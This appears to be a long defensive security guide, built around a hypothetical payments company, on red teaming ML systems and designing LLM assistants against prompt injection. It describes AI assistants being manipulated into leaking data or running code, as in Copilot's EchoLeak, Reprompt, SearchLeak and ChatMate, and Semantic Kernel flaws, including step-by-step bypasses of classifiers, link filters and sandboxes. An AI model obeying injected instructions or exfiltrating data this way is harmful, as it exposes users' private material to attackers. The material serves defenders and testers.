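Microsoft's red team identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to mitigate them. This keeps the testers independent, but somebody in each product team must understand the red team's reports well enough to act on them. The figures also average roughly one operation per product over several years. Larkfield's classifier changes every month, so it would need much more frequent testing.

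Companies that buy tests from outside need to check that the testers have the right skills. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government run exercises in which experts attack the systems of leading AI companies. It says that traditional red teams are very good at breaking into infrastructure but typically know little about attacking models, while specialists in model security may lack the practical skills of a government's hackers. It names Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits as firms that could carry out the attacks on models. Larkfield already pays a firm to attack its servers every year, so it should ask which models that firm has attacked before extending the contract to the classifier.

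*AI Integrity* also recommends giving testers full access and knowledge of the defences in the first round, then removing these advantages in later rounds. That order would suit a small budget, because the testers wouldn't spend paid days working out how Larkfield's system works.

Others want the two professions to test systems together. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) calls for red-team programmes that combine expertise in AI, security engineering and software infrastructure. In a survey by Kakkad and colleagues, one professional suggested "purple teaming", in which the red and blue teams work side by side, and another wanted companies to hire attackers to try to break their systems. Neither source tested whether joint exercises find more flaws.

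Companies are also involving people from outside both professions. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports that red teams increasingly include policy analysts, product managers and experts in the product's subject, many of whom may not know the terms for attacks on models. Larkfield could invite its payment reviewers to take part, since they see what real fraudsters try.

### Moving people for a few months

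A company can also reassign staff temporarily. In April 2026 Anthropic began a push to strengthen its defences and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

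The main results that Anthropic lists concern infrastructure. For example, its staff reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The company says the push missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, where the breaches it disclosed in July had happened. Transferring many engineers can evidently get a lot done quickly, but people still have to decide which parts of the system to examine. The engineers also return to their old jobs, so the company needs someone to keep up the work.

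Microsoft had done something similar in 2002. According to Kumar and colleagues, who worked there, it stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs and paired security experts with developers. This grew into the Security Development Lifecycle, which added security checks to each stage of development. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between the 2000 and 2005 versions of its database, SQL Server. The versions compared were released years apart, so other changes may explain some of the fall. These are still the most encouraging figures for bringing the two groups together, though they come from ordinary software.

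### The evidence on security champions

Mink and colleagues say that champions have proved effective in ordinary software teams. In the research they cite, champions made developers more aware of security, got them talking to security staff and encouraged them to adopt defences. Two case studies published in 2023 are less positive.

Gutfleisch, Schöps and colleagues (2023), in *Security Champions Without Support*, followed a large e-commerce company that appointed security champions in five software teams. They rated each team's practices with OWASP SAMM, a published scheme for measuring how far an organisation has adopted secure development, and held 15 interviews with champions and developers. Adoption varied widely between the teams, even though each had a champion. The champions differed in knowledge and commitment, but they agreed that managers and the company's security experts gave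 them too little support. Five teams are too few to separate a champion's influence from that of a good manager or a period of lighter work.

The second case study comes from Visma, a large Norwegian software company. *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects* (Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues, 2023) draws on a survey of 73 champions there and 11 interviews. Champions who had volunteered gave different motivations and described different tasks from those whose managers had assigned them to the role. Visma had trouble introducing champions to the role, communicating with them and training them. The study relies on what champions said about their own work, so it can't establish whether their teams' software became safer.

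*Caring Not Scaring* (Menges, Hielscher and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a workshop that prepared apprentices to be security champions. It concludes that training has to suit the people who receive it, and that an organisation also needs to prepare for champions and support them once they start.

A champion may be more useful if security staff also listen to her. Becker, Parkin and Sasse (2017), in *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture*, point out that security managers usually base policies on the official description of how people work, which differs from what people do day to day. The researchers want employees to help make the rules workable. Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, contrasts this with the usual practice of choosing champions to represent a policy that others have already decided. At Larkfield, the security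 team might want to block any classifier that a known attack can fool. The champion could explain that this would block every release, and suggest limiting how often the attack may succeed.

None of these studies was about ML teams, and no known study measures how champions or embedded security engineers affect the security of models. Weak support is probably a problem in ML teams too. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies handle issues such as fairness, safety, privacy and security in AI. It finds that awareness has grown and the work has become more routine, but practitioners often still lack the expertise, training and organisational support to do it well.

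A champion in an ML team may also start with less knowledge than one in a software team. Mink and colleagues note that many software developers in earlier research knew about common vulnerabilities and how to deal with them. Most participants in their own study had misunderstood, or never heard of, at least one of the ideas behind attacks on models.

Practice might help. Kakkad and colleagues gave 15 students two capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles whose solution reveals a hidden code. Twelve solved the easier one, which involved training a model. The harder one required them to poison a bakery chatbot's training data so that it misclassified a cookie, and nobody succeeded in the 15 minutes allowed. Afterwards, more of the students saw a connection between machine learning and security. They were volunteers who were keen on security or puzzles, so ML engineers may be harder to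 persuade. Larkfield could try the same exercise with a copy of its own classifier and allow an afternoon for it.

### Objections to putting an expert in the team

Mink and colleagues themselves warn that when one person in an ML team is known for security, everyone else may stop thinking about it. Earlier studies found that developers who rely on designated experts tend to treat security as the experts' responsibility, and several recommend involving the whole team. So the champion shouldn't do all the security work. If engineers each run the attack tests on their own changes, they have to look at the results, and the champion can help with any they don't understand.

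An embedded engineer's independence is harder to protect. Working with the ML team every day may make her reluctant to delay its release, particularly if the head of ML decides her pay rise. Larkfield can leave her pay and appraisal with the head of security, but she will still be judging defences she helped to build. Someone who had no part in the work, such as an outside tester or another security colleague, should therefore attack the model before a major release.

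If a company keeps its security staff apart to protect their independence, ML engineers may avoid them. In interviews reported in *DASP* (2022), a study of how organisations adopt secure development practices, security specialists said that most developers see them as bearers of bad news. The study also found that developers were willing to adopt such practices if they could shadow specialists and learn how they handle security problems.

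Many small firms can't afford a specialist. The participant in Mink's study who worked in defence thought a company would need "three or four very expensive individuals", at a cost of millions of dollars a year. Larkfield doesn't face a defence contractor's enemies, but even one specialist may cost it too much. Suppose a specialist costs $180,000 a year. With the narrower hold on old accounts, Larkfield expects to lose $7,500 a month, or $90,000 a year, to evasion of its classifier. A specialist who prevented all of that loss would still cost twice as much as she saved, unless her work on other attacks made up the difference.

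If an ML engineer costs $150,000 a year, a champion who spends one day a week on security would cost about $30,000. She would cover that cost by preventing a third of the remaining loss. No study has measured whether a champion would prevent that much, but the company risks much less by trying.

Small firms may have to do this work even if they hire no one. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), which proposes a way to build test sets for language models, notes that small companies and individual developers increasingly need to red-team their own systems without a large organisation's resources.

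### A plan for a team of eight

Larkfield's eight-person ML team should start with a champion and a partner from the security team, and bring in outside testers once a year. This plan covers the fraud classifier. The application team, which built the invoice assistant, needs its own champion.

- **The champion.** One ML engineer volunteers and spends a day a week on security. The head of ML takes a day's worth of other work away from her. She doesn't need to be an expert when she starts. The UK Health Security Agency requires at least one champion in each of its delivery teams, and UKHSA's *Security champions* asks for a strong interest in secure development, supported by training.
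- **The security partner.** One security engineer spends a day every two weeks with the ML team. In the first month he trains a copy of the classifier himself with the champion's help, and she shadows him while he handles reports. He continues to report to the head of security.
- **Each month, before training.** The champion and a member of the data team look through the new records for signs of poisoning.
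- **Each month, before release.** The engineer who made the main change runs a saved set of attacks on the new model, and the security partner reads the results. If he and the head of ML disagree about the release, the head of payments decides, because she accepts the remaining risk.
- **Each quarter.** The whole team spends half a day with a payment reviewer, trying to get frauds past a test copy. They add whatever works to the saved attacks.
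- **Each year.** Outside testers with experience of attacking models spend a few days on the classifier, with full access to it.

With a 35-hour week, this takes about 40 of the team's 1,213 working hours each month, or a little over 3%. Most of that is the champion's time. One of the few published figures for the role comes from Secure Code Warrior, which sells security training. It says champions at the software company Sage might spend 3.5 hours a week, a tenth of their time, building skills. Larkfield's champion gets twice that because she has to do the work as well as learn it.

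Larkfield should also decide in advance how it will notice that the plan isn't working. Slides published by cryptovision (2025) list obstacles that researchers have found in champion programmes, including weak management support, conflicting duties, unsuitable training and the lack of clear goals. At Larkfield, they might appear like this:

| Sign of failure | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
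| The champion has missed two of her last four security days | She still has a full load of other work | The head of ML gives one of her projects to someone else |
| Only the champion ever reports a weakness | Her colleagues think that security is her job | Each engineer presents the attack results for his own changes |
| Nobody has added to the saved attacks for six months | The quarterly sessions have stopped, or the team lacks ideas | The security partner brings in recent fraud cases |
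| A model went live after failing an attack test, and nobody accepted the risk | The tests have no effect on releases | The head of ML holds each release until somebody signs |
| The security partner has agreed with every release for a year | He has grown too close to the team, or lacks the standing to object | The head of security has a colleague repeat his last review |
| Outside testers quickly find a simple attack that the team missed | The champion's training was too general | The testers spend their last day teaching the team |

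The number of known weaknesses will probably rise in the first few months, because until now nobody at Larkfield has looked for them. The head of ML shouldn't treat the rise as a failure or mark the champion down for it.

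## Build the system so that a fooled model does limited harm

Champions and outside testers will find some attacks on Larkfield's models before criminals do, but not all. End-to-end design therefore assumes that someone will eventually send the invoice assistant a message nobody has tested, and that the model will follow it. The application team traces everything a stranger's text could cause once it enters the system, then decides what the ordinary software will allow if the model does exactly what the stranger wants.

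David C starts from the same assumption in an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He urges developers to treat language models as "confusable deputies", according to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*. A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using authority the outsider lacks. Here, a stranger uses a white-text invoice to get the assistant to request a payment from a customer's account, which the stranger can't do directly. In an older post, the NCSC warned of the consequences in "a system that accepts unchecked input from the LLM", which is the kind of system Larkfield built.

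### From a stranger's e-mail to a payment

The application team draws the path, since it wrote the connections.

| Stage | What happens | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| **Mailbox** | An e-mail arrives | Anyone who knows the customer's address |
| **Prompt** | Larkfield's software joins its instructions to the e-mail | Larkfield and the stranger |
| **Model** | The supplier's model returns text or a request to use a tool | Larkfield, the supplier and the stranger |
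| **Application code** | The code turns the model's output into a payment request | Larkfield, and the stranger if the code doesn't check the output |
| **Payment system** | The money leaves | Larkfield and the customer |
| **Customer's screen** | The assistant's reply appears, with any links or images in it | Larkfield, and the stranger through the model |

Data can leak through the screen, which people tend to omit from such drawings because nothing seems to happen there. To display an image, a browser has to request it from somewhere, and that request can carry data out.

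Next, the security team marks the security boundaries. David C points out that language models don't enforce a boundary inside the prompt, between Larkfield's instructions and the e-mail. The first boundary Larkfield can enforce comes after the model, where the output reaches the application code. The security team should also mark the boundaries between one customer's data and another's, and between the customer's screen and the outside world.

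The application team then treats everything the model returns as untrusted input. In an analysis of flaws in its own software for building agents, Microsoft (2026) applies this rule to any value that a model can influence and pass to a tool. Larkfield's assistant could return a form with fixed fields for the supplier, invoice number, amount, due date and account number. Ordinary code checks that the amount is below the customer's limit, that Larkfield hasn't already paid the invoice and that the customer has approved the account. It takes the customer's identity from her login, never from the model. If a check fails, the code holds the request without trying to repair it.

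These checks don't depend on spotting hidden instructions, so they also catch a criminal who skips the white text and sends a false invoice with his own bank details.

The head of applications removes every permission that the assistant doesn't need. It needs read-only access to an invoice folder and the ability to draft payment requests, but it doesn't need to send e-mail or edit the list of approved accounts. While it works for one customer, its credentials should open only that customer's folder, so that no instruction can make it fetch another company's invoices. The product manager has to agree to these cuts because customers will notice some of them. For example, an assistant that sees only the invoice folder can't tell a customer whether a supplier has replied about a discount.

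A person should approve actions that are hard to undo before the system takes them. The product manager decides which actions qualify, and the application team builds the approval screen. If customers have to approve everything, they will soon click yes without reading. If a customer receives 60 invoices a month and three name an account she hasn't approved, she is much more likely to read the requests if she is asked about only those three. Ordinary code should fill in the screen from the payment record, showing the full account number beside the old one, because the stranger can also influence a description written by the model. Larkfield can also hold the first payment to any new account for a day to give the customer time to cancel a mistake.

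Finally, the security team monitors the system using records that the application team's software keeps. For each payment request, the records should link the e-mail, the model's version and output, the result of every check and the approver's name. An alarm should go off immediately if the assistants of five unrelated customers all request payments to the same new account in one afternoon, because somebody has probably sent all five the same malicious invoice. The held requests do no damage, and the security team learns from them of an attack that no filter recognised.

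### EchoLeak and the ways out of Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their e-mails and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending an employee one e-mail. The attack, which they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), didn't require the employee to click on anything. When she later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it might retrieve the outsider's e-mail along with her internal documents.

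Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace how the attack got past each of Microsoft's safeguards:

1. A classifier looked for e-mails that tried to give Copilot instructions. The attackers worded theirs as a business request to the human recipient, and the classifier let it through.
2. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential data into a web address in its answer. A filter removed outside links, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them, and the attackers used another.
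3. The address belonged to an image. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, so she didn't have to click.
4. A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, so the service carried the data to the attackers.

Only the first two steps depended on how the models processed the e-mail. The faulty link filter, the automatic image request and the Teams service that would fetch anything are ordinary web-security problems. A web engineer could have fixed any of them without knowing about language models, and fixing the right one would have stopped the theft even if Copilot still followed the instructions in the e-mail.

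Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published the CVE in June. It had no evidence that criminals had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first prompt injection used to steal data from a live AI product, but researchers had already demonstrated a similar attack. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 flaw in the same product, in which a phishing e-mail made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. That attack needed one click, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

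Reddy and Gujral propose several defences of varying strength. One is to put tags around text from outside the company and instruct the model to ignore any commands between them. This may help, but it relies on the model following that instruction, and an attacker can try to write text that overrides it. They also propose access control based on provenance, meaning where a piece of text came from, which ordinary code can enforce. For instance, the code could refuse to add confidential files to a conversation that already contains a stranger's e-mail. Users would lose some useful answers, since people often want Copilot to compare an outside e-mail with an internal document.

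The easiest precaution for Larkfield is to display the assistant's replies as plain text, without outside images or clickable links. This gives a stranger one less way to get invoices out.

### Semantic Kernel and a hotel search that ran code

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source kit for building agents. In May 2026 Microsoft described two serious flaws that its researchers had found in the kit and its developers had fixed.

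The first, CVE-2026-26030, was in a search feature. To demonstrate it, the researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search function with the word "Paris". The function pasted that word into a line of code and ran the line. An attacker who could influence the agent's input could get the model to pass code instead of a city name, and the computer would run it. The researchers used a single prompt to open the calculator program on the host machine, but an attacker could have run something more harmful.

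The kit's developers had expected this kind of trouble, so the software checked the line against a list of forbidden names before running it. The researchers got past the check with names that weren't on the list. The repaired version mainly uses lists of what is allowed, such as comparisons, simple arithmetic and a few safe functions. Developers who use the kit had to upgrade to version 1.39.4 or later, but they didn't have to rewrite their agents, and nobody had to retrain a model.

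The other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, arose because a developer had accidentally labelled a function as a tool for the model. The kit lets agents run code in a sandbox on another machine, and the function copies files out of that sandbox. An injected prompt could have the model write a harmful program in the sandbox and copy it to a folder whose contents run when the user next signs in. Microsoft removed the label so that the model could no longer call the function, and added a check on where files may go.

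After these repairs, a stranger may still be able to fool the hotel agent, but the worst he can do through the search function is make it look for hotels in the wrong city.

Microsoft compares these flaws to those of the early web, including SQL injection. The National Cyber Security Centre warns against the comparison, and Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports the centre's concern that people who make it are putting their systems at risk. In this case, each is right about a different part of the attack. Running whatever code the model passes on is very like SQL injection, and programmers know how to prevent it. The comparison fails for the earlier step, persuading the model to pass on the code, because no known change to the model reliably prevents that. A manager who hears that the CVE has a patch may wrongly conclude that the agent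 can no longer be fooled.

A patch also doesn't show whether anyone exploited the flaw before it was fixed. Microsoft advises anyone who ran a vulnerable version to work out the dates between installing it and upgrading, then search the machine's records from that period for signs such as the agent starting unexpected programs. Larkfield can do this only if it kept the records.

Other kits have similar problems. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported a chain of flaws, beginning with untrusted web content, in AutoGen Studio, a tool for trying out agents. Larkfield's application team should therefore keep a list of the kits it uses and assign someone to install their updates.

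### What patching one path at a time achieves

Researchers have kept finding ways to get data out of Microsoft's Copilot products. Three attacks published within about a year worked in much the same way.

| Attack | How the instructions got in | How the data got out | What the victim did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EchoLeak** (June 2025) | An e-mail that Copilot retrieved | An image request, passed on by Teams | Used Copilot normally |
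| **Reprompt** (January 2026) | A link that filled in Copilot's prompt | A web request, made twice | Clicked the link |
| **SearchLeak** (June 2026) | A link that filled in a Copilot search | An image request, passed on by Bing | Clicked the link |

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack that affected the personal version of Copilot but not the business one. Copilot's safeguard for removing private data from web requests covered only the first request, so the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice. In their test, the safeguard removed a secret phrase from the first request and left it in the second. Their server could then keep sending Copilot new questions based on its earlier answers.

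SearchLeak worked on the business version of Copilot. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web code in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but it ran only once an answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it sent the image request before the safeguard ran. Bing was on the list of approved sites, and its image search would fetch any address, just as the Teams service had. The researchers were surprised that a link could still fill in a prompt, since they had used the same technique in Reprompt five months earlier. Users had little chance of noticing the attack, and because the link led to a real Microsoft address, The Next Web thought anti-phishing tools were unlikely to flag it.

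Each patch closed a real way to steal data, and Microsoft was right to make it. But all three attacks relied on the assistant being able to read private material, take in text from an attacker, and send something out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. None of the patches removed any of these three conditions in general.

Suppose an assistant has four ways for a stranger's text to get in and five ways for data to get out, which makes 20 combinations. A patch that blocks one combination leaves 19, while completely closing one way out leaves 16. If the assistant can't read private data in any conversation that contains a stranger's text, an attacker can't use any of the 20 to steal that data.

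Later attacks support this reasoning. In August 2026 Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) described another one-click attack on the personal version, which Microsoft had taken eight months to patch. In December Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reported three more flaws in the business version, together called ReLeak, that could be exploited without the user clicking anything. According to Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, the security company Cato Networks had reported them to Microsoft in July and August. One again sent data through an image request that Bing passed on. Another saved a file containing a link, which Microsoft's background software then fetched. The third sent data directly out of a sandbox that, according to Microsoft's documentation, had no outgoing connection. The account doesn't establish whether the Bing route was the same one used in SearchLeak,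 but it was at least the same kind of route.

This record is limited evidence because researchers publish the attacks that work, and nobody knows how many others Microsoft's patches and filters stopped. Copilot also attracts more attention than most products. The finders of CoSnitch and ReLeak knew of no criminal use of either. The series still shows that a company can't assume a patch will stop the next attack, but it isn't evidence that Copilot's users suffered many thefts.

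A company can close a whole class of routes for leaking data by giving up a feature. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon stopped displaying links in Amazon Q for Business's answers after researchers found a leak through them. Varonis recommends a less drastic measure: reviewing every approved site that will fetch an address supplied by someone else. That review would have flagged both the Teams service and Bing.

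An outgoing connection also has to be blocked at every layer of the system. In February 2026, the security company Rubrik reported an attack called ChatMate to Microsoft. A document with hidden instructions gave the attacker a two-way channel to the victim's Copilot. Copilot's sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine running it did, and a flaw in the sandbox software let the attack reach that machine. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* adds that Microsoft fixed the flaw in April and paid a $48,000 reward. Larkfield's security team should test for itself that the connections it means to block are blocked.

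### Designs that keep strangers' text away from decisions

Several researchers have proposed ways to design an agent so that untrusted text can't control its actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can be made reliably safe with today's models, so each design makes the agent less flexible.

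| Pattern | How it works | A use at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| **Action selector** | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A customer types a request, and the model picks "show unpaid invoices" |
| **Plan, then execute** | The model fixes the steps before it reads any outside text | An e-mail can't add a payment to a request for a summary |
| **Map-reduce** | A separate model call reads each document and returns a narrow answer | One malicious invoice can't change how the assistant reads the others |
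| **Dual model** | One model uses tools but never sees outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | The model that reads invoices can't request payments |
| **Code, then execute** | The model writes a short program for the task, and ordinary software runs it | The program reads an invoice, checks it and drafts a request |
| **Context minimisation** | The software drops text that later steps don't need | The e-mail is gone by the time the assistant writes its reply |

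Setting the steps in advance doesn't solve Larkfield's main problem. If a customer asks the assistant to pay this month's invoices, the plan is to read each invoice, find the amount and account number, and request the payment. A malicious invoice can succeed without changing that plan if it gets the criminal's account number into the right field.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that deals with this by tracking data as well as controlling the steps. One model receives only the customer's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the e-mails and extracts the values the program needs. The software that runs the program labels every value with where it came from and who may see it, and checks those labels against a set of rules before each use of a tool. At Larkfield,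 the account number would be labelled as coming from a stranger's e-mail, and a rule could require the customer's approval before any money is sent to that account.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as managing e-mail and using online banking. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of the tasks with security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. An earlier version of the paper reported 67%. The drop of seven percentage points is small compared with the benefit of stopping thefts, but a benchmark result is little guide to how customers would feel about the failed tasks. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which would raise Larkfield's bill from its supplier.

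The guarantee covers only what the rules cover. Somebody at Larkfield still has to decide which accounts need approval, and a bad rule would allow a theft even if the software worked perfectly. CaMeL also doesn't prevent the second model from misreading an e-mail, so a stranger might still get it to report that an invoice is overdue when it isn't. And if a customer tells the assistant to follow whatever instructions an e-mail contains, the steps depend on the stranger's text and no one can set them in advance.

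Larkfield's assistant does one job, so it doesn't need all of CaMeL. A model without tools can fill in the invoice form, and fixed code can do everything after that. The application team could build this in a few weeks, and customers would lose only the ability to give the assistant unusual instructions.

### Filters against an attacker who adapts

Larkfield could also buy a filter that looks for malicious instructions in e-mails, or ask its supplier for a model trained to ignore them. Vendors often report that such defences stop nearly all attacks, but these results usually come from a fixed set of known attacks, whereas a criminal can change the message until it works. Researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer knows about the defence and works to beat it.

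Two studies from 2025 tried this on published defences. Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* and got past each one more than half the time. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including filters and specially trained models, in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of the 12 had originally reported near-zero success rates for attackers.

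The researchers had more skill and computing power than a typical invoice fraudster, and could make many attempts. A filter will still stop low-effort attacks, which are probably the majority. But the two studies are a good reason to ignore a vendor's detection rate unless somebody has tried hard to get attacks past the product.

In the Copilot attacks of 2026, people adapted to defences in a live product. The people who devised Reprompt made it repeat its request after noticing that the first one failed. For CoSnitch, Varonis' researchers asked Copilot why a link couldn't run a prompt automatically. Copilot explained which protections prevented this and mentioned an undocumented setting. The researchers added that setting to a link, and the prompt ran.

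### How much a second layer adds

Security teams often combine several imperfect defences, hoping that one will catch what another misses. How well this works depends on whether the defences fail on the same attacks.

Suppose criminals send Larkfield's customers 1,000 malicious invoices. A filter misses 5% of them, so 50 get through. An approval step stops 90% of malicious requests. If the two defences fail independently, the approval step stops 45 of the 50 and five succeed:

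1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5

The last number in that calculation should be the approval step's failure rate on the messages that got past the filter, which could be much higher than 10%. Across all 1,000 messages, the approval step would miss 100, and those might include all 50 that the filter missed. All 50 would then succeed, and the approval step would add no protection.

| Assumption | Past the filter | Past both |
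|---|---:|---:|
| The defences fail independently | 50 | 5 |
| Half of the messages that pass the filter also fool the customer | 50 | 25 |
| Every message that passes the filter also fools the customer | 50 | 50 |
| Criminals adapt to the filter and 90% get through, but approval fails independently | 900 | 90 |

The result would be zero only if customers caught every message that the filter missed. Larkfield shouldn't plan on that, because the failures are likely to overlap. A filter lets through messages that look like normal business, and customers are inclined to approve those same messages. EchoLeak's e-mail got past Microsoft's classifier because it read like a request to a colleague.

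Larkfield can reduce the overlap by choosing defences that rely on different information. The filter uses the e-mail's wording, but the check on the account number doesn't, so clever wording has no effect on that check. It fails for other reasons, such as a criminal having already persuaded the customer to approve his account. When the customer does have to decide, she could phone the supplier on a number she already has, to get information the criminal didn't write.

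The bottom row of the table also shows where to spend money. Once criminals have adapted to the filter, improving it may bring little lasting benefit. If Larkfield instead improves the approval step so that it stops 99% of malicious requests, successful thefts in that row fall from 90 to nine.

### When the model's judgement is the product

The measures so far work because the invoice assistant can be useful without making the final decision. But Larkfield uses the fraud classifier to decide which payments to trust, so a fraudster who fools it has already got what he wanted. The classifier also has no mailbox to read and no tools to misuse, so there are hardly any permissions to remove.

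Larkfield could have people approve payments instead of the classifier. At a million payments a month and $4 a review, that would cost $4 million a month. Larkfield could also limit the damage with fixed rules. Suppose the payment system lets an account receive no more than $2,000 a day in first-time payments. A fraudster with ten old accounts could then take at most $20,000 a day, even if the classifier approved every fraudulent payment. But the limit applies to everybody, so a bakery that wants to buy a $5,000 oven from a new supplier has to wait. The application team can't set the limit low enough to stop all fraud without also stopping most of Larkfield's business.

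Limits like these give the security team more time to notice an attack. But the limits don't separate honest payments from fraudulent ones, so the ML team still has to make the classifier harder to fool. The team can do this by checking the training data, adding the fraudster's methods to the saved attacks, and accepting some loss of accuracy where the head of payments agrees.

Some uses of language models have the same difficulty. In David C's example of a system that scores CVs, the recruiter can stop the model from sending e-mail or opening other candidates' files. But a candidate who hides instructions in his CV doesn't need the model to do either. He wants a high score, and the recruiter can't forbid the model to produce scores. If a wrong score would matter, a person has to read the CV.

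## Test the fix and close the report

Larkfield has two repairs to check, and the two engineers checking them would not accept each other's evidence. The application team has written the rule that holds any payment request naming an account the customer hasn't approved. When a security engineer resends the researcher's white-text invoice, no money moves, so he wants to close her report. The ML team has retrained the fraud classifier on more examples of small frauds through old accounts. An ML engineer finds that the new classifier misses a smaller share of test frauds, so she wants to close the retired investigator's report.

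### What each team means by "fixed"

The security engineer repeated the reported attack, as he would for an ordinary bug. With a language model, that test may cover only one version of the attack. If the application team had only deleted white text from incoming e-mails, the attack in the researcher's invoice would have failed, but the same instruction in tiny grey letters might have worked.

The ML team expects a fix to lower the attack's success rate. This rate can cover many variants of an attack, but even a low rate may be enough for a patient attacker. If retraining reduces the share of a certain type of fraud that the classifier lets through from 70% to 5%, the ML team has made a large improvement. A fraudster who sends 50 such payments still has a 92% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

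*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a bounty that brought the two views together in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. There, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel that included the model's developers judged 200 reports against the model's documentation, which the organisers had deliberately filled with claims that no model could meet. The panel most often rejected reports for giving one example of a known type of failure without showing a pattern.

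The organisers had warned participants in AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* that a reporter needs a representative set of examples to prove a tendency, although single examples show testers where to look.

One security engineer first submitted single prompts that made the model produce harmful text, and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. The panel then offered $50 for an interesting prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. By the end of the first day, it had stopped paying for single jailbreaks because participants could mass-produce them. The engineer learned to demonstrate broader failures and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small payments. They worked with the panel, so their account gives the vendor's view.

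In a review on AI Village's site, a participant says the panel asked him to compare the failure rate he observed with the rate in the model's documentation. He asked whether reporting a flaw required a knowledge of statistics, and this comparison does require some. Suppose the documentation gives a failure rate of 2% and a tester observes 5%. If he made only 20 attempts, 5% is a single failure, and a model with a true failure rate of 2% would fail at least once in about a third of such tests.

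For Larkfield, one successful theft is enough to open a report, but closing it takes a rate.

The panel also accepted a fix that changed only the documentation. After a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, the panel amended the documentation to rule out that use. McGregor and colleagues expect this to prevent harm among responsible users, though they didn't measure the effect. Larkfield can close some model-quality reports in the same way, by narrowing the documented uses. But a disclaimer won't deter a criminal, so a report in the security queue needs a change that also works against people who ignore the documentation.

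### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the engineer sends a malicious invoice to a repaired assistant 300 times and it never works. The true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test, set that chance to 5%:

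(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper limit is 3/300, or 1%. If the attack worked 1% of the time or more, the engineer would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean test. The attack could still work less often than that.

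A criminal may be content with an attack that works 1% of the time. If he can try it 500 times, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so he has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 500 attempts at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.3% |
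| 3,000 | 0.10% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

To be confident that there is less than a 5% chance of any of 500 attempts succeeding, the engineer needs about 29,000 trials without a successful attack, or 58 for every attempt the criminal can make. Reducing the number of attempts often takes less work. If Larkfield could reliably cut a criminal off after ten malicious invoices and stop him from coming back under another name, about 580 such trials would give the same assurance.

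The engineer should choose the number of trials before he starts. If an attack works 1% of the time, someone who makes useless changes and runs ten batches of 300 trials has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one batch in which the attack never works, and may think that the last change fixed the flaw.

### An attacker who learns from each failure

These formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Sending one invoice repeatedly to one version of a language model nearly meets these assumptions, because the output varies by chance, but the resulting limit applies only to that invoice. If the engineer sends ten different wordings 30 times each and none works, the 300 trials still cover only ten wordings, and the share of all such wordings that would work could be as high as 26%.

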